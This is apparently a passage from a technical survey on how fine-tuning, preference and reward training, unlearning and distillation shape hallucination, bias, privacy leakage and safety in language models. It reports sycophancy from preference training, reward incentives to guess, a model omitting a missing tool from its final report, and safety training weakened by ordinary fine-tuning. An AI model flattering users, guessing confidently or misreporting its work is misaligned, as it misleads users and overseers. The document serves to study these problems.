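The questions in training examples can mislead a model, just as the answers can. If they nearly always ask about things in the picture, the model learns to accept whatever a question assumes, which may be why LLaVA answered "yes" to almost everything on POPE. In 2023 Fuxiao Liu and colleagues built a set of 400,000 visual instructions that included negative examples. One might ask about a dog in a picture without one, and the answer would correct the mistake. Models fine-tuned on this set hallucinated less,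 and a balanced mix of positive and negative examples worked best. The examples have to cover the errors that developers want to prevent, as they do when models are trained to decline if an image is missing.

Another approach starts before the language model has seen any images. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on text with relevant background information c placed before the response r. The loss for an instruction i covers only the response:

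−Σ log p(r_k | i, c, r₁, …, r_k₋₁).

The model can therefore lower its loss by using the background text instead of recalling the answer, and training does not reward memorizing the background. Across 11 tests that supplied background text, accuracy averaged 5.5 points higher than after standard fine-tuning.

The tendency to use supplied information partly carried over to images. The researchers built image-reading models from both kinds of language model and gave them the same visual training. POPE scores rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points across three base models, and the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell, for example from 9.3% to 7.3% with Llama 2. However, the share of responses with at least one hallucination rose for two of the three, from 39.8% to 47.2% and from 34.4% to 40.2%. The paper marks higher values on this measure as better, although in AMBER, the benchmark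 it comes from, higher values mean more faulty responses.

The method also made models gradually lose knowledge they had already learned, so *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* suggests switching to a normally tuned model when no background information is available. The method suits a product that always supplies documents better than one that relies on the model's stored knowledge.

### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

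Bias in a pretrained model affects products that use its representations directly, as the average correlation of 0.83 in the retrieval study by Ghate and colleagues suggests. Of the study's 114 analyses, 42 were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 concerned social groups, and their average correlations were similar, ranging from 0.78 to 0.91 across four experiments.

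Earlier work on fine-tuned models had found much weaker transfer. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies. Although they removed the pronouns, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". Reducing the bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning barely changed this ratio. Even a version with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of disparities across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

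The biographies explained most of the disparity. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the recognition rate for "she" biographies relative to "he" biographies. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. A retrieval system produces its results directly from the representations, but in a fine-tuned classifier, hundreds of thousands of labeled examples determine which features count, and they can recreate a bias that developers have just removed.

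However, balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies didn't help the pretrained model either. The biographies of male and female nurses probably still differed in their other words. Steed and colleagues also tested a classifier of toxic comments, where adding noise to the pretrained model or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) examined fine-tuning a model to reduce bias before it learns its final task, and Steed and colleagues report that this can help.

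Tests from the past two years have had mixed results. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected ten CLIP encoders with different levels of bias to the same frozen language model and trained only the projectors. None of 28 correlations between an encoder's bias and the finished system's bias was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). The researchers suggest that training adapts every encoder's output to the same language model, which makes the systems more alike. But with only ten encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate transfer of bias.

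Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities when answering questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan. In Llama 3.1, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with LoRA for decision-making tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The resulting models were fairer than models that had kept their original bias in 23 of 27 comparisons.

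Most of the gains were small. The gap between the rates at which Llama predicted a high salary for men and for women fell only from 0.308 to 0.303, and a similar gap on a small credit dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.118. Still, the consistency of the improvements is evidence that some upstream bias survives. More of it may survive here than in the RoBERTa experiments because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen.

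General instruction tuning also leaves much of a model's bias in place, as *Bias after Prompting* found. In Mistral 7B, the average difference between how often the model chose an occupation for "he" and for "she" fell only from 40.9% to 34.1%. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that weight changes trained to reduce bias in base models also reduced bias when added to their instruction-tuned versions. Its conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning can't modify biases from pretraining is too strong. The RoBERTa results show that fine-tuning for a specific decision, with many labeled examples, can largely replace those biases with the biases of the new data.

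Developers should therefore measure bias on the final task, whatever the base model's scores. Avoiding pretraining isn't a good solution. In image classification, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that pretrained weights raised accuracy, particularly for disadvantaged groups, though they didn't consistently narrow the gaps between groups.

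### Personal data in small training sets

Fine-tuning data is often more sensitive than web data, and models can memorize it more easily. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on 5,000 patient letters for ten passes, both the repetition and the small size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity make memorization easier. In the experiments on forgetting, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts. It also learned all of a million pairings between random identifiers and countries, which have much the same form as a patient number paired with a diagnosis.

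These rates come from training for many passes and measure answers to direct questions, not the extraction of whole documents, but they suggest which defenses are worth trying. Stopping after one or two passes should help, because the model learned the format before it learned most of the new facts. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on new facts at 1% in the small model, but the developers would need to check that this works in their own model. LoRA alone offers no protection, since it stored as many new facts as full fine-tuning. Self-distillation protects old knowledge, but the model still stores the new records.

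Developers can also remove names and numbers, delete repeated records, or use private training, which somewhat reduces accuracy. Facts that change or that only some users may see are usually safer in a database with access controls than in the training data.

Fine-tuning can also expose personal data from pretraining. A model may still store an email address that it no longer gives when asked, and fine-tuning on a few similar examples can make the address accessible again. In December 2023 *The New York Times* reported that researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a short list of Times employees' names and email addresses. The model then supplied addresses for other employees, and 80% of the work addresses were correct. Work addresses tend to follow a pattern, so some of these may have been guesses. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer list could cause a similar leak by accident.

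*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), by Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues, found that personal details that appeared late in training could make a model memorize similar details it had encountered earlier. This effect accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments. Adding some people's details also increased memorization of other people's, by as much as 7.5 times. A privacy test that covers only the new records would miss both kinds of leak, so developers should also test for personal data from pretraining.

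### Weakened safety training

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmless instruction data, including Alpaca, made them comply with harmful requests more often. Such data consists mostly of helpful answers and contains few refusals, so nothing in the loss preserves the model's tendency to refuse. Mixing safety examples into the new data reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. A company that adapts a released model should repeat the safety tests afterward, even if its data is harmless.

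## Training on preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, whereas preference and reward training mostly scores responses the model writes itself. This can make the model better than the examples, but it also reinforces any behavior that scores well, including flattery and lucky guesses.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a rater reads two answers to a question about back pain and picks the better one. The reward model that learns to predict such choices is usually a language model modified to output a single number. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

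P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is predicted to prefer either one with a 50% chance. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. Accuracy affects the score only if raters can recognize it and prefer it.

Training then adjusts the language model π to maximize the average, over the answers it writes, of

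r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the penalty for drifting away from that copy. It is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared, and a model that drifts too far can find odd text that scores well. If training strikes the best possible balance, the result is

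π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

This formula shows how preference training can amplify a bias. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. The reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 1, the trained model favors A by 7 to 3, just as the raters do. With β = 0.1, it favors A by almost 5,000 to 1, so it almost never gives B, even though 30% of raters prefer it.

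Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can skip the reward model and minimize

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]),

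where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected. This is simpler and cheaper, but the model still learns from the same choices.

When a question has a known answer, a program can replace the raters. Developers train reasoning models largely in this way. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program usually checks only the answer. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer i gets an advantage

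Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

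### Why guessing pays

Under that reward, a model asked for a stranger's birthday should always name a date. If the date has a probability p of being right, the expected score is p, which is higher than the zero given for "I don't know" even when p is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

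The same incentive applies when developers choose between versions of a model by their test scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. The researchers therefore argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests reward guessing. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

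Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, an error costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. One that is 80% sure should abstain, since answering would cost it 1 point on average. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions because a model that doesn't know the penalty can't tell when a guess is worthwhile.

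The proof shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it. Preference training also reduces some of the falsehoods that models copy from their data.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which matches the rule above at t = 0.5. Suppose a model answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives both responses the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives "I don't know" a positive advantage.

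Llama 3.1 8B was trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four sets, without being able to look anything up. The original model got 32.1% right and 53.1% wrong on average. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised these figures to 36.7% and 63.3%, so the model no longer abstained. With the three-way reward, it got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong, and abstained on 48.5%.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. Raising a from −0.5 to 0.5 therefore raises the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%. In a test where the model received retrieved documents, this change cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8% and raised abstention from 15.4% to 33.7%. Right answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 works best, but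 they judged this by right answers minus wrong answers, which is the same quantity the model is trained to maximize when the reward is neutral. A hospital that considers errors much worse than abstentions might prefer 0.5.

A fixed reward for abstaining can also make a model settle on abstaining too early. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that, early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that affect abstention. Abstaining gets a positive advantage in every group with only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model can learn to abstain on everything before it has learned to find the right answers. Once it always abstains, all rewards are equal, so learning stops.

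Their alternative varies the reward for abstaining from question to question. Abstaining is penalized as much as an error if any answer in the group is right, but earns the full reward if none is. To delay abstention, they first train on part of the data with a right-or-wrong reward. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

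| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 44% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28% |

Gao and colleagues present KARL as the better compromise, but whether it is depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, KARL scores higher than the fixed reward only for thresholds below 60%. KARL treats a question as answerable if the model gets it right even once in a group of attempts, which discourages abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

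Two other experiments found a similar trade-off. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a trained Qwen3-8B model abstained on 55.2% of one question set and 27.5% of another, mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered incorrectly. It lost less than 15% of its original accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

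### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is, which leaves the decision to the user. Damani and colleagues reward an answer with stated confidence q by

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by stating q = p and by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

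Some forms of the confidence term can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. One is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, another standard way to score forecasts. With this term, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get a total reward of 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Damani and colleagues tried rewards that allow such gaming but didn't demonstrate the gaming on practical datasets.

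In one experiment, a base model with 7 billion parameters was trained on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing. A right-or-wrong reward gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, about the error one would expect from a model that claims near certainty every time. Adding a confidence term to the reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and reduced the error to 0.03. The improvement carried over only partly to six other question sets on new subjects. There, the model trained with the confidence term had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for right-or-wrong training and 0.40 for the base model, and its accuracy was slightly higher than that of either.

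Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the more direct approach of putting a random threshold t in each training question and deducting t/(1 − t) for errors. In preliminary tests, the model refused too often even at t = 0, where errors carry no penalty, and its refusal rate hardly changed with t. The researchers then had the model state its confidence, rescaled the scoring rule and averaged it over all thresholds, which gives the same reward that Damani and colleagues use. A model can thus learn the rule for every threshold at once, and software can apply the user's threshold afterwards.

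After training on mathematics, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 39.5% of a set of very hard problems, compared with 36.1% after right-or-wrong training, and its calibration error was 0.18 rather than 0.56. On factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues call this comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) and Grok 4 (0.31), although it is well above Grok 4's error. The trained model got only 5.8% of these questions right, so an error of 0.46 suggests that its stated confidence still averaged about 50%.

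### Flattery and whose preferences count

A rater who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which model response human raters chose. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a flattering response above a plain correction of a misconception 95% of the time. Helpful, well-explained corrections usually scored higher than flattery, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering response still scored higher almost half the time.

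Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. If 55% of them prefer the agreeable answer and the model is initially equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 0.1 makes it give the agreeable one about 88% of the time. Some sycophancy was already present before this stage, as the comparisons of base and adapted models showed.

In a well-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. That May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard test results looked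 good and users in a trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Reward models can also favor some groups of people over others. About 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with US opinion polls and found that models trained on human feedback were closer than base models to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. This doesn't prove that the raters caused the shift, because the models differed in other ways too.

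Joel Mire and colleagues tested reward models in *Rejected Dialects* (2025) on matching texts in African American Language and mainstream white American English. The models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts and often gave them lower scores. They also favored replies in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American Language. A more varied group of raters would help, but a single reward model still merges their preferences, and a small KL penalty β lets the majority's view displace the others. Developers therefore need to check scores for each group separately.

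### Hallucination in reasoning models

In April 2025 OpenAI reported in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that the reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The card also gives the shares of right and wrong answers. If the model abstained on all remaining questions, these two shares add up to the share of questions it tried to answer.

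| Model | Right | Wrong | Attempted | Errors among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI attributes the increase to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. That accounts for part of it, but the error rate per attempt also rose, probably because o3 attempted harder questions that o1 declined. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. One would expect this if o3 knew about as much as o1 and guessed more often, although the totals can't rule out other explanations. o3 scores higher than o1 (59 to 47) under right-or-wrong grading, but lower (26 to 31) if each error subtracts a point.

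The smaller o4-mini attempted fewer questions than o3 but still made more errors, which OpenAI attributes to the limited knowledge of small models.

Longer answers also need a per-claim measure of factuality. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, compares four models that could search the web.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
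|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no extended reasoning) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main (no extended reasoning) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 thinking (reasoning) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

A claim by o3 was no more likely to be wrong than one by GPT-4o, but o3 made more claims, and slightly more of its responses contained a major error. GPT-5's reasoning version made more correct claims than the main version, and its error rate was less than half as high. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to raise the error rate per claim, at least when the model can look things up. But the models also differ in other ways, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

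Independent tests have found that training for reasoning can make models less likely to abstain from answering. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on questions that have no known answer, rest on false assumptions or leave out necessary information. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, with declines even in mathematics and science.

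Some leading models still guessed often in 2026. On a test of factual knowledge by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model doesn't get right, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates mostly measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and can't be compared with OpenAI's error rates per claim.

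OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The gain was largest at low reasoning settings. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that required a search tool but made the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will report honestly on what it has done, but newer training has made these reports more honest.

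Reasoning about an image carries an additional risk, because the text a model writes draws attention away from the image. Attention weights sum to 1, so if a model spread them evenly, an image of 576 tokens would get 85% of the attention alongside 100 tokens of text and 22% alongside 2,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025), Chengzhi Liu and colleagues found that as reasoning grew longer, the models they tested attended less to the image and hallucinated more about what it showed. The best reasoning length depended on the task.

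A model that pays less attention to the image may still be using it indirectly, because its earlier text may already describe the relevant details. If that description is wrong, more reasoning about it won't help unless the model checks the image again. This may be one reason extra reasoning has helped less with visual perception than with text.

### Preference training with images

Preference training can teach a vision-language model to avoid hallucinated objects without teaching it to use the image. Suppose raters compare captions of kitchen photos, and the captions they reject often mention a refrigerator that isn't there. The model can reduce its loss by learning from the text alone to mention refrigerators less often, even when the kitchen has one.

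Fei Wang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *mDPO* (2024). When they removed the images from the preference data, direct preference optimization worked about as well as it did with them. Their solution adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | v, q)/π_ref(y_w | v, q)] − β log [π(y_w | v′, q)/π_ref(y_w | v′, q)]).

Here q is the question, v is the original image and v′ is a small crop that leaves out most of the image. If training changes the probability of the preferred answer equally for both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at log 2, or 0.69. To lower the loss, the model has to respond to the image.

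*mDPO* also adds a term that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less probable than it was before training. Ordinary direct preference optimization depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so its objective can improve while both become less likely. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from about 55% to 49% with the ordinary method and to 36% with *mDPO*.

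However, cropped images are easy to recognize, so a model might learn to distrust them without examining whole images more closely. Similarly, in the experiments on declining invalid images, training with black images didn't teach a model to notice a wrong X-ray. Shengguang Wu and colleagues use a harder contrast in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025). They pair two images that differ in a small detail and give each a matching text. Each image matches its own text but not the other's, so the model can't succeed by rejecting one kind of image. They report up to 22% less hallucination.

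Both studies used fairly small open models, and neither shows how much commercial models rely on text when they learn preferences. Developers can test this by repeating the training without the images. If the scores on visual tests barely change, the preference data has taught the model little about using images.

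## Unlearning, distilling and compressing a trained model

After training a model, a company may remove someone's data from it, train a smaller model to imitate it, or store its weights with fewer bits. Each of these steps can affect what the resulting model leaks, how often it hallucinates and how it treats different groups, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What counts as unlearning

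Suppose a hospital has trained a model on patient letters, and one patient asks it to delete hers. The surest method is to train the model again without her letters, but this is too expensive for a large model. Unlearning changes the existing weights to get nearly the same result. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define the target precisely. If D is the training data and F is the set of records to forget, unlearning is exact when

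Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(D \ F).

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Unlearning is approximate if the two distributions differ by less than a chosen amount, which researchers can express with the ε and δ of differential privacy.

Some researchers want to reserve the word "unlearning" for making a model behave as if it had been retrained without certain data, because many papers use it for models that merely stop giving certain answers. For example, a model that refuses every question about a patient does well on a test that looks for few correct answers, but it doesn't meet this definition, because a model retrained without the patient's records would sometimes guess right. The definition also fits stereotypes poorly. A stereotype usually comes from a huge number of pages, not a list of records, so nobody can say which data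 the retrained model should leave out.

Most methods fine-tune the model on two goals at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the common form, which minimizes

average of L_forget over F + α · average of L_retain over other data.

L_retain protects the model's other abilities, and α sets how much that matters. The simplest choice for L_forget is log p(y | x), the log-probability of the text to forget, so that training makes this text less probable. This method, gradient ascent, has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the part of direct preference optimization that concerns rejected answers:

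L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ), where r = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

The push weakens as the text becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, it falls to 18% of its initial strength when r reaches one ten-billionth.

Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal state toward a random direction whenever it processes text it is meant to forget. Refusal training teaches the model to say "I don't know". Editing replaces the old answer with a new one, which teaches the model to hallucinate if the new answer is false.

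All these methods need someone to choose F, and a person who wants a song or book removed rarely knows which documents contain it. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that unlearning documents retrieved by search did not make models suppress only the requested text. Unlearning a set chosen with knowledge of the test almost eliminated the requested passages, but also suppressed others and made some models less capable.

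### Removed or suppressed

A proper test of unlearning compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, does this by measuring how strongly each model favors correct answers over wrong ones. Some later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and check only whether the unlearned model has stopped giving the correct answers.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, examined whether such counts can be used to distinguish removal from suppression. Kaleem trained two small models, GPT-2 and a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to remove 48 of these facts. For comparison, Kaleem trained models without those 48 facts and built others that hid them. Unlearning changed only the upper layers of the models that hid the facts, so the lower layers still represented them exactly as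 before.

The answers couldn't distinguish a model that hid the facts from one that had never learned them, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 means no difference. Other checks could distinguish the two. One is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the city from the model's internal state. Another is to fine-tune the model on half of the forgotten facts and measure how many of the others it recovers. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing Qwen3 from a model that never learned the facts.

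| Check | Facts hidden on purpose | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Recovery of other facts after fine-tuning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the true city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

RMU appeared to have removed the facts when the model was probed, but fine-tuning easily restored them. The evidence against NPO is weaker because its recovery score is only slightly above 0.5, and Kaleem's check used only one model that had never been taught the facts.

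The last row shows a different problem. Every unlearned model gave the true city a much lower probability than a model that had never learned it. In GPT-2, the typical probability was about 1 in 8,000 for the model that had never learned the city and less than 1 in 100 trillion after NPO. About two thirds of that drop (in logarithms) was general damage, because it also affected people whom no model had learned about. The rest was specific to the forgotten people, so an unusually improbable answer could reveal what someone had deleted. These were tiny models and one-word facts, and larger models may behave differently.

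Forgotten facts can also return when somebody fine-tunes the model on harmless data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget ten authors from TOFU. They then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors or on questions asking for the names of different authors. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other facts brought back none of the forgotten names, while the similarly worded questions brought them back after a few updates.

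The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) reported that training an unlearned model on data more closely related to the forgotten topic restores more of what it forgot. Yoon and colleagues found that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so the models were trained for different numbers of steps. With equal steps, most of the difference disappeared, and in one test meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. One plausible explanation is that unlearning had partly taught the model to withhold answers to a certain form of question. Rewording the questions in varied ways before unlearning made the facts less likely to return.

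### Forgetting a person in text and in pictures

A model that reads images can recall the same fact from a name or a photograph. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning carries over between the two, using facts about 250 well-known people, places and works. They unlearned the facts using either text alone or text with images, then asked each question by name and by photograph. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget, with NPO applied to all weights.

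| Data used for unlearning | Question names the subject | Question shows the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with images | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Text-only unlearning left most of the knowledge accessible through images. Unlearning with images carried over to text somewhat better, but even the best result left the model answering almost half the questions. Text-only unlearning also cut the model's accuracy from 82.3% to 67.4% on related subjects it was supposed to remember.

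Unlearning replaced some of the forgotten facts with false ones. Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania, but some unlearned versions of the model answered "Lancaster" or "South America" instead of "I don't know". Scores on POPE, a general hallucination test, stayed within about half a point of the original 88.4 after the lighter, LoRA-based unlearning, so such a test can miss errors about the forgotten subject.

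Removing single facts about a person may also leave the person recognizable. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 60 invented people, each with 24 images and a set of personal records, then tried to make the models forget five of them. In Qwen3-VL-4B, one method cut recall of personal details from 98.6% to 44.8%. But when questions combined clues such as a picture and a family relationship, the model recovered the answer 75.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% before unlearning. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 45 questions, which would make the increase only two answers, but the method clearly did not reduce recovery. Another method removed nearly all the details of the five people, but also those of the 55 people the model was supposed to remember.

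### What a student model learns from its teacher

Distillation uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token by minimizing the same KL term that self-distillation uses to limit forgetting. In hard distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated.

Soft distillation seems to pass on little memorized text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages, a student with distillation and a baseline without it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the teacher reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.33% of the passages, the baseline for 0.17% and the student for 0.07%. The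 student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not.

The likely reason is that ordinary training pushes the probability of each correct token toward 100%, even in a passage that a small model can't otherwise predict, while soft distillation lets the student stay uncertain. Most of the text the student did memorize was repetitive and easily compressed, which developers can identify in advance. When the researchers removed the 706 passages the student had memorized and distilled again, the new student memorized only four.

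Hard distillation gave the same overall rate, but the student picked up 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorized, compared with 18 under soft distillation. The researchers had prompted the teacher with the openings of its own training passages, which makes recitation more likely, so other prompts might pass on less. The soft-distilled student also trained directly on the original passages, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a student can learn private text that only its teacher has seen.

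Hard distillation probably also passes on false statements, since the student learns from the teacher's errors too. The teacher's true statements can include facts that are new to the student, and learning them may interfere with facts it already knows, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student model through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists named that animal as its favorite more often. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

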